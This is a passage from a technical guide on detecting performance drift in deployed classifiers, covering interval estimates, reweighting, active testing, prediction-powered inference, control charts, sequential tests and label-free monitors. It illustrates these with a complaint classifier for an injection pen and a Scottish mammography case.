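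With 17 catches out of 20, the rate is again 85%, but the interval runs from 62% to 97%. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch 17 or fewer in 7.5% of such sets, so the organisers can't rule out bad luck. This is why it helps to report results as fractions as well as percentages, as FDA recommends.

The accepted 95% is also an estimate. If it came from 190 catches out of 200, the comparison has to allow for chance in both samples. If the two sensitivities were equal, the probability of nine or more of the 19 misses falling among the pen complaints would be about 1.4%. The fall is still hard to explain by chance, but the evidence is weaker than it appeared in the first calculation.

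"Undecided" outputs can change the conclusion. Suppose the model could answer "undecided" and had done so for four of the nine missed complaints. Dropping those four would bias the result. FDA suggests calculating the measures twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Sensitivity is then 55 out of 60 (92%, with an interval from 82% to 97%) or 51 out of 60. The higher figure no longer establishes that sensitivity has fallen. It is the right figure to use if a person promptly reads every undecided complaint, but not if those complaints wait in a queue for weeks.

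All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. The organisers may learn little more from twenty complaints about one faulty batch of pens than from one, because a model that misclassifies one of them will probably misclassify the others.

### Reweighting an enriched set

One in five complaints in the challenge set is high-risk because the organisers looked for serious ones. The share is much smaller in ordinary use, so the raw totals are a poor predictor of what staff will experience.

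To correct for this, the organisers need to know each case's probability $\pi_i$ of entering the set. A case with a probability of one in ten stands for ten cases. If $a_i$ is 1 when the model and the experts agree and 0 when they don't, the estimated agreement in use is

$$\hat{A}=\frac{\sum_i a_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

Suppose staff had already given each of the 2,000 pen complaints a provisional rating without using the model, and the organisers drew cases at random within each rating. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the experts confirmed every provisional rating.

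| Rating | All pen complaints | In the set | Weight $1/\pi_i$ | Agreements in the set | Agreements after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 51 | 85 |
| Medium | 500 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 375 |
| Low | 1,400 | 140 | 10 | 124 | 1,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | | 250 | 1,700 |

Agreement is 83.3% in the set and 85% in use, but positive predictive value falls from 74% to 45%, because after weighting only 85 of the model's 190 high ratings are right. A manager who read only the raw table would expect about three in four high ratings to be right.

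If the experts change a provisional rating, the case keeps the weight of the group the organisers drew it from. A complaint drawn from the low group that the experts then rate high still represents ten complaints. Giving it the high group's weight would make the model's hidden misses look rarer than they are.

Sensitivity stays at 85% in this example only because the organisers drew the high-risk complaints at random. Suppose they had instead taken all 40 that had led to an injury report and a random third of the other 60. If the model caught 38 of the 40 and 13 of the 20, it would still have caught 51 of 60. But each of the 20 represents three complaints, so the 13 count as 39, and the model's estimated sensitivity in use is 77 out of 100. The exact interval for 51 out of 60 no longer applies, and because of the unequal weights, the 60 cases give only about as much precision as 45 equally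 weighted ones.

Cases without a known probability of selection can't be weighted. If a colleague contributes ten memorable complaints from a private file, the organisers can list the model's errors on them but should leave the complaints out of any estimate of performance in use.

### How an average hides the failure

Before the launch, the model agreed with the experts on 96% of all complaints, and it still does so for the older products. The pen accounts for 5% of traffic. Overall agreement is now

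$$0.05\times 0.85+0.95\times 0.96=0.9545,$$

or 95.45%. The fall of about half a percentage point is smaller than the ordinary sampling error in a random test of 1,000 complaints. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the firm would need about 10,000 expert decisions. The 60 high-risk pen complaints reveal the larger problem for a tiny fraction of that effort.

If the firm required only 90% overall agreement, the model could rate every pen complaint wrongly and still pass, because the older products alone contribute 91.2 percentage points. FDA discourages using overall agreement on its own and asks for results by site and relevant subgroup, which would have shown the model's poor performance on pen complaints.

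### How many cases are enough

The quickest way to demonstrate high sensitivity is with a set in which the model misses nothing. A model with sensitivity $p$ catches all $n$ independent high-risk cases with probability $p^n$. If that probability is at most 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the true sensitivity is above $p$. Solving $p^n=0.05$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}.$$

Rounded up, the answer is 59 cases for $p=0.95$ and 29 for $p=0.90$. The number needed is approximately $3/(1-p)$, so showing a sensitivity of 99% takes about 300 cases. If the model had caught all 60 high-risk pen complaints, the firm could have claimed a sensitivity of at least 95%.

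This claim is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the lower end. A two-sided interval has only 2.5% there, which lowers the limit for 60 out of 60 to 94%. The test plan should therefore specify the kind of interval as well as the required figure.

The 59-case test is short, but even a model with a true sensitivity of 99% will fail it 45% of the time by missing at least one case. Sanayei and colleagues used a calculation that allows for some misses. With an expected sensitivity of 95%, they needed 68 positive cases for an 80% chance that the lower confidence limit would stay above 85%. For 68 cases, the exact calculation allows up to five misses.

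| Sensitivity to demonstrate | High-risk cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the truth is 95% | Chance of passing if the truth is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| At least 90% | 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| At least 85% | 19 | 0 | 38% | 83% |
| At least 85% | 68 | 5 | 88% | Over 99% |

So 59 and 68 are answers to different questions, although they are close. Of the 68 cases, 19 are enough to demonstrate a sensitivity of 85% if the model makes no mistakes, and the other 49 give a good model a fair chance of passing. According to the preprint's table, raising the lower limit from 85% to 90% would take 203 positive cases. For unusual findings, Sanayei and colleagues accepted a limit of 70%, which takes only 19 positive cases. They used 20 images, too few to distinguish reliably between a sensitivity of 95% and one of 85%.

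They describe their table as giving the number of images needed to be confident that a model performs below expectations. The calculation does the reverse, because it gives the number needed to be confident that the model is above a minimum. The difference matters when a firm writes its acceptance criterion. Suppose the minimum for high-risk pen complaints is 85%:

| Caught | Exact 95% interval | Evidence of a fall below 95%? | Evidence that it is above 85%? |
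|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% | No | No |
| 51 of 60 | 73% to 93% | Yes | No |
| 59 of 60 | 91% to nearly 100% | No | Yes |
| 550 of 600 | 89% to 94% | Yes | Yes |

If the model fails only when the organisers can prove that its performance has fallen, the firm can make a pass more likely by testing fewer cases. A score of 17 out of 20 would pass and 51 out of 60 would fail, although the error rate is the same. Requiring the interval's lower limit to exceed the minimum is safer, because a small set then counts against the model. However, a class with fewer than 19 high-risk cases cannot pass under this rule, even with a perfect score. A firm can define the draft annex's "adequate statistical confidence" in numbers by stating the minimum, the type of interval and the permitted number of misses in its test plan.

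### Choosing informative cases

If nobody has rated the pen complaints beforehand, finding 60 high-risk ones at random takes about 1,200 expert decisions. Active testing is meant to reduce that number. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the experts' decisions and is used to estimate where the classifier is likely to be wrong. Software then samples those cases with a higher probability, and the organisers correct for the uneven sampling.

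Without the correction, the results make the classifier look worse than it is, as the experiments in *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed. The usual remedy is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. For a pool of $N$ cases and a budget of $M$ expert decisions, it estimates the error rate as

$$\hat{R}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_m\,\ell_m,\qquad V_m=1-\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1-\frac{u_m}{q_m}\right).$$

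Here $\ell_m$ is 1 if the classifier and the experts disagree on the $m$th case and 0 if they agree, though the severity penalties can replace these ones and zeros. The software chose that case from those remaining with probability $q_m$. If every remaining case were equally likely to be chosen, the probability would be $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$, $V_m$ would be 1, and the formula would reduce to an ordinary average. In a pool of 2,000 complaints with 100 expert decisions, the first case chosen gets a weight of 0.24 if its probability was five times the average, and 4.8 if it was a fifth of the average.

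*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that random sampling is also unbiased, so active testing is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance. Whether it does depends on the surrogate. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in 1,000 trials of 500 labels each. On two standard image collections, random sampling was more accurate than LURE, probably because the surrogate poorly predicted where the errors were.

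A surrogate is most likely to be poor on a new class. If it was trained on complaints about older products, it may predict with high confidence that the classifier handles the pen well, and give pen complaints a fifth of the average probability of selection. A sample of 100 expert decisions across all products would then include about one pen complaint on average, with a 37% chance of including none. The estimator is still unbiased over many repetitions, but the firm runs the test once. It will usually get an estimate that is slightly too good, and occasionally one that is far too bad because a single pen error carried a large weight.

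The correction fails if some cases have no chance of selection. A keyword filter meant to remove irrelevant complaints before the draw could also exclude relevant ones that use unfamiliar words. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues avoid zero probabilities by mixing a small share of uniform random selection into every draw. The firm can also reserve a fixed number of expert decisions for the pen.

Active testing can also help find rare high-risk cases, but it makes the estimates less certain. Suppose the surrogate ranks the 2,000 pen complaints, and the 200 most suspicious contain 80 of the 100 high-risk ones. If the experts decide all 200 and a random tenth of the rest, they will find about 82 high-risk complaints in 380 decisions, compared with 19 in 380 random ones. But the two found in the random tenth each represent ten high-risk complaints. If the model catches 74 of the 80, its estimated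 sensitivity is 94% if it catches both of these, 84% if it catches one, and 74% if it misses both. The organisers should therefore spend more decisions on the complaints that the surrogate ranked as less suspicious, even though most of them will not be high-risk.

### Combining expert decisions with model outputs

Another way to use a second model is prediction-powered inference, in which experts decide a random sample of cases and the model assesses those cases and many more. The organisers compare the model's outputs with the experts' decisions on the sample to correct for the model's mistakes, so they never treat its output as a reference decision.

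Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the experts find that the classifier rated case $i$ wrongly, and let $f_i$ be 1 if the second model flags that rating as wrong. With $n$ cases decided by experts and $N$ others assessed only by the second model, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\right),$$

where $\tilde f_j$ are the flags on the other cases. The basic method sets $\lambda=1$. Suppose that the experts find errors in 16% of 200 random pen complaints. The second model flags 14% of the same complaints but only 13% of the remaining 1,800. The sample seems to have been slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate falls to $16+(13-14)=15\%$, which corresponds to 85% agreement.

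A newer version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ from the data and so relies less on the second model if its flags are uninformative. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule for the saving when $N$ is much larger than $n$:

$$\frac{n_{\text{with second model}}}{n_{\text{experts only}}}\approx 1-\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the flags and the experts' findings. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of pen complaints, and the second model flags 60% of those errors and 5% of the correct ratings, $\rho^2$ is about 0.34. Two hundred expert decisions would then do the work of about 300. The second model has to be a separate one. If the firm used the labels of the classifier under test, the flags would always be zero and would save nothing.

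The gain is less certain with few labels, because the organisers have to estimate $\lambda$ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when PPI++ does worse than expert labels alone. For PPI++ to do better on normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. For yes-or-no decisions, the threshold also depends on how common errors are. The paper also found that intervals tend to be too narrow if the organisers use the same labels both to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the error rate. Splitting the labels into halves and swapping their roles avoids this, but it raises the required correlation to 0.35 for normal data with 20 labels.

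Both papers assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A new class breaks this assumption if the experts have labelled only older products. Suppose that on those products the experts find errors in 4% of ratings and the second model also flags 4%, so the correction is zero. If the second model flags 6% of pen complaints, the organisers will estimate 94% agreement even if the true figure is 85%. Adding more unlabelled pen complaints will narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. An enriched set causes the same problem unless the organisers weight its cases first.

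The firm can remedy this by having experts label a random sample of pen complaints, which may be small at first. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, propose using labels from related groups to recalibrate the model's predictions, while still drawing a separate conclusion for each group. In a large human-annotation study, this made the intervals substantially narrower when labels were scarce. The firm could borrow labels from other injectable products, but they will help less if pens fail in ways that syringes don't.

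Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the two approaches by applying LURE's weights after subtracting the part of each error that a second model predicts. In their experiments, this was generally more accurate than random sampling or LURE alone, although with one setting it only matched random sampling on one of the image collections. The pools were standard research datasets, and 500 labels is more than many firms can afford in a round. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to repeated checks over time, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A classifier may still perform inadequately without triggering an alarm.

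For the pen, the firm would do best to have experts decide every high-risk complaint it can find and a random sample of the rest. It can avoid more expert labeling on the older products, which make up 95% of traffic and have given a second model plenty of examples to learn from.

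## Separating drift from chance and from other causes

A model can fail a round by chance, and the risk grows with every result the organisers check. Suppose they test ten subgroups, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Over four quarterly rounds it rises to 87%. In practice the tests are rarely independent, because the same panel decides all the cases, and an unusually strict one will lower all ten scores together.

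The textbook remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Suppose each subgroup has 60 high-risk cases and an accepted sensitivity of 95%. The organisers would raise an alarm at nine misses instead of seven. If a subgroup's true sensitivity has dropped to 85%, the correction lowers their chance of detecting the drop in that round from 82% to 56%.

Retesting reduces false alarms with less loss of sensitivity to real drops. The organisers keep the limit of seven misses, but when a subgroup reaches it, they collect another 60 high-risk cases from that subgroup and raise the alarm only if these also include seven or more misses. The probability of a false alarm anywhere in the ten subgroups is then below 1% per round, and the organisers still detect the drop to 85% two times in three. But collecting the extra cases can take months for a new product,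 and until the retest is complete, people should rate that subgroup without the model.

### Control charts

Judging each round separately also wastes information, since several mediocre results in a row are more worrying than one. Factories have long used control charts to track a series of results.

A control chart for proportions has a centre line at the usual error rate $p$ and an upper limit at

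$$p+3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases per round. Suppose the experts decide 200 random complaints each quarter and usually find errors in 4% of the model's ratings. The limit is 8.2%, so 17 errors raise an alarm. By chance alone, this happens about once in 330 rounds.

If the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the chart raises an alarm after 2.3 rounds on average. If the rate rises only to 6%, the alarm takes between ten and eleven rounds on average, or more than two and a half years. The chart's reliability also depends heavily on how accurately the centre line is set. If the true error rate was 5% all along, the chart raises a false alarm once in 42 rounds on average.

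A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better for small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess errors. If $x_t$ is the number of errors in round $t$, the organisers calculate

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

and raise an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ lies between the usual number of errors, here eight, and the number they want to detect, here twelve. With $k=10$ and $h=13$, false alarms are at least 350 rounds apart on average. Suppose five rounds have 9, 13, 12, 15 and 14 errors. The sum goes from 0 to 3, 5, 10 and 14, which is an alarm in the fifth round, although no single round came near 17.

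With these settings, the CUSUM takes about seven rounds to detect a rise to 6%, which is faster than the first chart but still almost two years of quarterly tests. It is slightly slower than the first chart at detecting a rise to 8%. Both charts need the same kind of sample in each round, because harder cases will produce more errors even if the model hasn't changed.

### A test that allows any number of looks

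An organisation may want to check its results after every case or batch and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary confidence limits don't allow this. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard lower confidence limit with a nominal error rate of 10%. The limit kept to that rate when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%.

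Sequential tests keep their error rate however often anyone looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a version based on betting that is simple enough to work out by hand. For high-risk complaints, it could run as follows:

1. The firm sets the highest acceptable miss rate, $\varepsilon=5\%$, and the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, $\delta=5\%$. The alarm limit is $1/\delta=20$.
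2. It chooses a stake $\lambda$ before seeing the results, for example $\lambda=2$.
3. Starting from 1, it multiplies the running total by $1+\lambda(z-\varepsilon)$ for each high-risk complaint, where $z$ is 1 if the model missed it and 0 if the model caught it. The factor is 2.9 for a miss and 0.9 for a catch.
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 20. Otherwise it carries the total over to the next round.

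If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is $0.05\times2.9+0.95\times0.9=1$, so the total has no tendency to grow, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The probability that the total ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, however long testing continues.

With 20 high-risk complaints per round, four rounds might look like this:

| Round | Misses in 20 | Factor for the round | Running total |
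|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.07 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.07 | 6.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.07 | 26.4 |

One round with three misses in 20 cases is weak evidence, but after the third such round, the running total of evidence passes 20 and the firm can conclude that sensitivity has fallen. This flexibility requires only slightly more evidence. If the firm had tested 60 cases at once, this method would have needed eight misses to raise an alarm, while an ordinary test would have needed seven.

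The size of the drop in sensitivity matters much more. With the same stake, the test needs about 50 high-risk complaints on average to detect a drop to 85%, but nearly 300 to detect a drop to 90%. A smaller stake would reduce the number needed for the drop to 90%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern for a related method, with a shorter expected delay when the shift does more harm.

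A good record can delay the alarm. After 100 catches in a row, the total is about 0.00003, and the test would need about 200 high-risk complaints to detect a drop to 85%. The firm can avoid this by starting a new test every round, keeping the old ones running, and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the guarantee then changes. False alarms will eventually happen, but on average no sooner than $1/\delta$ rounds, which is five years with quarterly rounds and $\delta=5\%$.

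Timans and colleagues also warn that their guarantee holds over time but not across several tests running in parallel. For ten subgroups, the firm could raise each limit from 20 to 200. It would then need about 80 high-risk complaints per subgroup to detect a drop to 85%.

The example treats the accepted 5% miss rate as known. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty in the acceptance test by calculating an upper limit for the original error rate and a lower limit for the current one. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. In one simulation with 1,000 acceptance cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, the uncertainty added about 2.5 points to the threshold. A smaller acceptance test leaves more uncertainty, so a firm that ran one will find it hard to show that its classifier's error rate has risen.

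If drift may be gradual, the method tests the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for eight rounds and 15% from then on. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't exceed the 10% limit until the seventeenth round. Restarting the test after each satisfactory year would shorten the delay.

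### Checking the machinery, the inputs and the experts

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the organisers can look for the cause. For a locked model that gives the same output for the same input, a few reruns rule out much of what could have happened:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the stored anchor inputs | Outputs have changed | The model, its threshold or the surrounding software |
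| Put retained physical objects back under the camera | Results have changed, but not on stored images | Cameras, lighting, positioning or the objects themselves |
| Score fresh cases | Results are worse, but anchor outputs are stable | New kinds of input, or a new decision standard |
| Have experts decide old cases again without seeing the earlier ratings | Ratings have moved | The experts' standard |

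If the anchor set's recorded scores differ only in the last decimal places, the cause may just be that the software is running on a different processor.

Stored inputs test only the steps they pass through. If a vial inspection system crops and brightens each photograph before classifying it, an anchor set of already cropped and brightened photographs can't reveal a fault in those steps. The organisers need to keep the raw photographs and feed them in at the start.

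When results on retained objects change, either the equipment or the objects may have changed. If ten vials with particles give weaker results than last year, the lamp may have dimmed or the particles may have clumped together. Running the same vials on a second machine helps, because clumped particles would affect the results on both machines. As with any defect kit, the vials need several runs.

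The organisers mix unmarked old cases into the new set to find out whether the experts' standard has changed. Even a consistent panel will decide some of them differently, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 15 of 100 old ratings change, with eight moving up and seven down, this is only ordinary inconsistency. If 12 move up and three down, the standard has probably become stricter, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

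The new ratings also show how much of the fall in agreement comes from the stricter standard. Suppose the model agreed with the experts on 90% of last year's cases and agrees on 80% of this year's. If it agrees with the new ratings on only 81% of last year's cases, the stricter standard accounts for nearly the whole fall. Retraining on more examples with the old labels would then reduce agreement further.

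When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay their mortgages early. A bank's model that predicts early repayment will then be wrong about how many borrowers do so, but it may still be right about which ones are most likely to. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tests the ranking separately by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and checking only whether they came from the loans with higher scores.

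Xu studied American mortgages from the Freddie Mac collection, using 20,000 loans per month. For one model, retrained every January, the AUROC (a measure of how well it ranked the loans) rose and fell from month to month between 2004 and 2015. Xu then redrew each month's repayments at random while holding the relation between scores and repayment fixed. This reproduced 78% of the variance in AUROC (95% interval 57% to 100%). A bank that investigated every dip would therefore have spent much of its time on dips caused by changes in the loans, the number of repayments or chance.

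From 2016 on, Xu tested this model against one frozen in 2015. The test for a wrong overall level raised an alarm for both in January 2018. The test for a relation weaker than the agreed limit never raised one for either. A third test, for any change in the relation, detected a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018 and a strengthening for the retrained one in August 2019. So a relation can change detectably and still be within the agreed limit. Xu proposes recalibration when the level is wrong and a review of the model itself when the relation falls below the limit.

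### An update that tripled the recall rate

In one well-documented case, an equipment change in a Scottish breast screening programme affected an AI model but not the people reading the same images. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screening examinations from NHS Grampian, which serves the Aberdeen area. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold.

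All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on this machine model. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations, from which it calculated a threshold of 0.2938. With the new threshold, they noticed that the recall rate on four of the machines had suddenly risen and stayed high, which the first threshold had not made clear. The rise came on a different date for each machine, and information stored with the images showed that the machine's software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on that date. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, didn't receive the update during the study.

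| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Several facts suggest that the update caused the jumps. Mia had not changed. The jumps appeared on each machine as it received the new software, which makes a sudden change in the women's health or age an unlikely explanation. The human reader did about as well as before, so the images had not become generally harder to read. The update contained several enhancements that could affect the images, and the study did not establish which was responsible.

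Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one. Few women with cancer had been screened since the update, so the researchers supplied another 35 positive cases to make the second threshold less uncertain. On 45,444 examinations not used for the calibration, Mia had a recall rate of 13.0% and detected 277 of 303 cancers. The first reader detected 261 but recalled only 5.4% of the women.

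Rerunning stored mammograms would not have revealed the problem. Those images had already been processed with version 1.7, so Mia would have given them the same scores as before. Only new images from the updated machines could have shown the change, and the organisers would then have needed to know which machine and software version produced each one. Any hospital planning a challenge test should therefore keep that information with its cases.

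The study tested one product on old examinations from one centre, so no woman was recalled because of Mia. It shows that a routine update can have this effect, but it doesn't show that most updates do. Other work suggests that differences between machines matter more widely. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) base that finding on one AI product, which they ran on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three devices. Their data included only 130 cancers, so the sensitivity for each device is a rough estimate.

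### When several causes coincide

The checks work best when one thing has changed. Suppose that a hospital installs a new version of its model in the same month that it begins taking patients from another clinic. If it still has the old version, it can run both versions on both groups of cases and might find these rates of agreement with the experts:

| | Earlier cases | Cases from the new clinic |
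|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 85% |
| New version | 93% | 78% |

Agreement has fallen by 17 points, from 95% to 78%. The new version's agreement is two points lower than the old version's on the earlier cases and seven points lower on the new ones. The hospital could attribute two points of the drop to the change of version and 15 to the change in patients, or seven to the version and ten to the patients. More cases would make the four percentages more precise, but there would still be no single correct way to divide the drop. The table is still useful for a decision, because it shows that the old version does better on both groups.

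For some causes, the hospital can't fill in such a table. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its warnings lead doctors to treat patients earlier, the patients' condition, the tests doctors order, and the relation between the measurements and the outcome may all change together. The hospital can't find out what would have happened to last year's patients without the warnings. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to work out how much each of these causes contributes to a fall in performance.

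A change in equipment can also affect the experts. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven imaging features, including machine version, X-ray exposure and breast compression. AuntMinnie reported in *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* that such settings affected both the AI models and the radiologists.

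If radiologists read images from a new scanner less accurately, having them blindly reread old images won't reveal this, because they still read the old ones as well as before. The model's agreement with them may fall even if the model is right, or stay high if both miss the same cancers. Biopsies and later diagnoses would help detect such errors, as would imaging a few consenting patients on both scanners, where the extra radiation is justified.

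Causes can also offset each other. A more lenient panel can hide a model's failure to recognise serious cases, leaving overall agreement unchanged. The organisers would then see no fall to investigate, so they should mix some old cases into every round, not only into rounds that the model fails.

The timing of a change is another clue to its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues associate abrupt drift with events such as a new guideline or device, and gradual drift with slow changes such as an ageing population. Quarterly rounds are too far apart to distinguish a sudden change from one spread over ten weeks. The model's daily outputs, which a hospital has without consulting experts, can narrow down the date, as they did in Scotland.

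### Monitors that need no labels

Monitoring software can use the inputs, the model's internal representation of them, or its outputs. A common test for the inputs is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For one measurement, such as average image brightness, it finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{reference}}(x)-F_{\text{current}}(x)\right|.$$

If 30% of the reference images but 45% of the current ones are darker than a certain value, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 1,000 images in each sample, a $D$ of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.006 is enough. A busy hospital will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter, unless it also sets a minimum $D$ for raising an alarm.

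Single measurements of an image miss many changes, so other monitors compare learned features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. One way to compare two samples of images is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of images within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. It can detect a new combination of features even if each feature looks normal by itself. A third kind of monitor tracks the model's average confidence, or the share of cases to which it assigns each label.

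Monitors of these kinds can raise frequent false alarms. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring with five common detectors, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the maximum mean discrepancy, on a dataset about adults' incomes. The statistical detectors raised moderate and persistent false alarms at standard thresholds. The paper warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

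A monitor may correctly detect a change in the inputs that doesn't raise the classifier's error rate enough to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the test images. Motion blur and a zigzag line drawn across the digit were easy to see, but neither consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points. Shifting the digit within the frame did exceed that limit, though people would hardly notice the shift. A monitor that measured how different the images looked would therefore have ranked these distortions in the wrong order of urgency. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored a classifier that gives a set of possible labels. Only the densest fog consistently made the set miss the correct label too often.

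The opposite failure, missing a real decline in performance, is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the precision (positive predictive value) of a classifier fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as simulated drift increased, but none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. They raised scattered alarms, some before the drift had any effect, because the software tested 22 features at every step and some exceeded the limit by chance.

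Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of monitoring an image classifier as they gradually added noise to its inputs. At each step, one case had a correct label and another 15 did not. The classifier's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600:

| Information used | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled cases only | None during the experiment |
| Labelled cases only | About step 800 |
| Both, with a second model's predictions for the unlabelled cases | About step 760 |

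The second model saved about 40 labels, but having a single correct label per step made a larger difference. The tests allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital or a drug manufacturer. A stricter limit would have delayed both alarms.

Some newer monitors try to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train several models and raise an alarm when their predictions disagree more than expected. They report few false alarms from harmless shifts and good results on a large set of hospital records. But their method still has the limit that Solozobov confirmed on loan data. If doctors adopt a new diagnostic criterion and the patients stay the same, the models will disagree exactly as much as before. Tan (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapts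 control charts to unlabelled data and tests them in simulations, but this method has the same limit.

Expert-scored tests have the opposite strengths. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting deterioration in medical AI, describes label-based checks as clear and direct but better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring. Detection can come very late if an organisation waits for labels to arrive by themselves. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a label-based detector raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall when labels arrived immediately. When labels arrived a year late, the simulation ended before the detector raised an alarm.

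In the Scottish case, a simple chart of the recall rate, which needs no labels, would have detected the change fast enough. In one month after the update, one machine recorded 332 examinations and a recall rate of 23.8%. With a usual recall rate of about 11%, the upper control limit for that many examinations is 16%. The hospital could have started investigating at the end of that month, without waiting for any diagnoses. It would still have needed radiologists' decisions or confirmed cancers to tell whether Mia was finding more disease or only raising more false alarms, and to set the new threshold.

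## Deciding whether to restrict, retrain or roll back

When a classifier fails a round, the organisation first has to protect the people whose cases arrive next, which it can do without knowing the cause. It also has to repair the fault, which can take longer and usually requires knowing the cause.

| Action | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Continue | Every subgroup met its acceptance criterion, on enough cases to count |
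| Test more cases | The result is poor, but chance could explain it |
| Block the subgroup | The model fails on one recognisable class, and those cases can wait |
| Send the subgroup to people | The model fails on one recognisable class, and those cases need a decision now |
| Change the decision threshold | The model still scores serious cases above the others, but the cut-off is in the wrong place |
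| Retrain | The model can't tell the new cases apart, and experts have labelled enough of them |
| Roll back | The trouble began with an update, and the earlier version does better on current cases |
| Suspend the model | Several classes fail, or nobody can tell which cases are affected |

One manufacturer's classifier caught only 51 of 60 high-risk complaints about a new injection pen. Suppose 2,000 pen complaints arrive each quarter, 5% of all complaints, and a person needs ten minutes to rate one. Rating all the pen complaints by hand would take about 330 hours a quarter, less than one full-time job. If the firm suspended the model altogether, it would need 14 people to rate all 40,000 complaints.

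Restriction works only if the software can recognise the affected cases. If the errors involve one product, such as the pen, the product number on the complaint form is a good way to identify them. The model's confidence is a poor way to do so, since the model may be confident even when it is wrong. If the errors instead affect reports written in an unusual style, no field on the form will identify them, and the firm may have to suspend the model.

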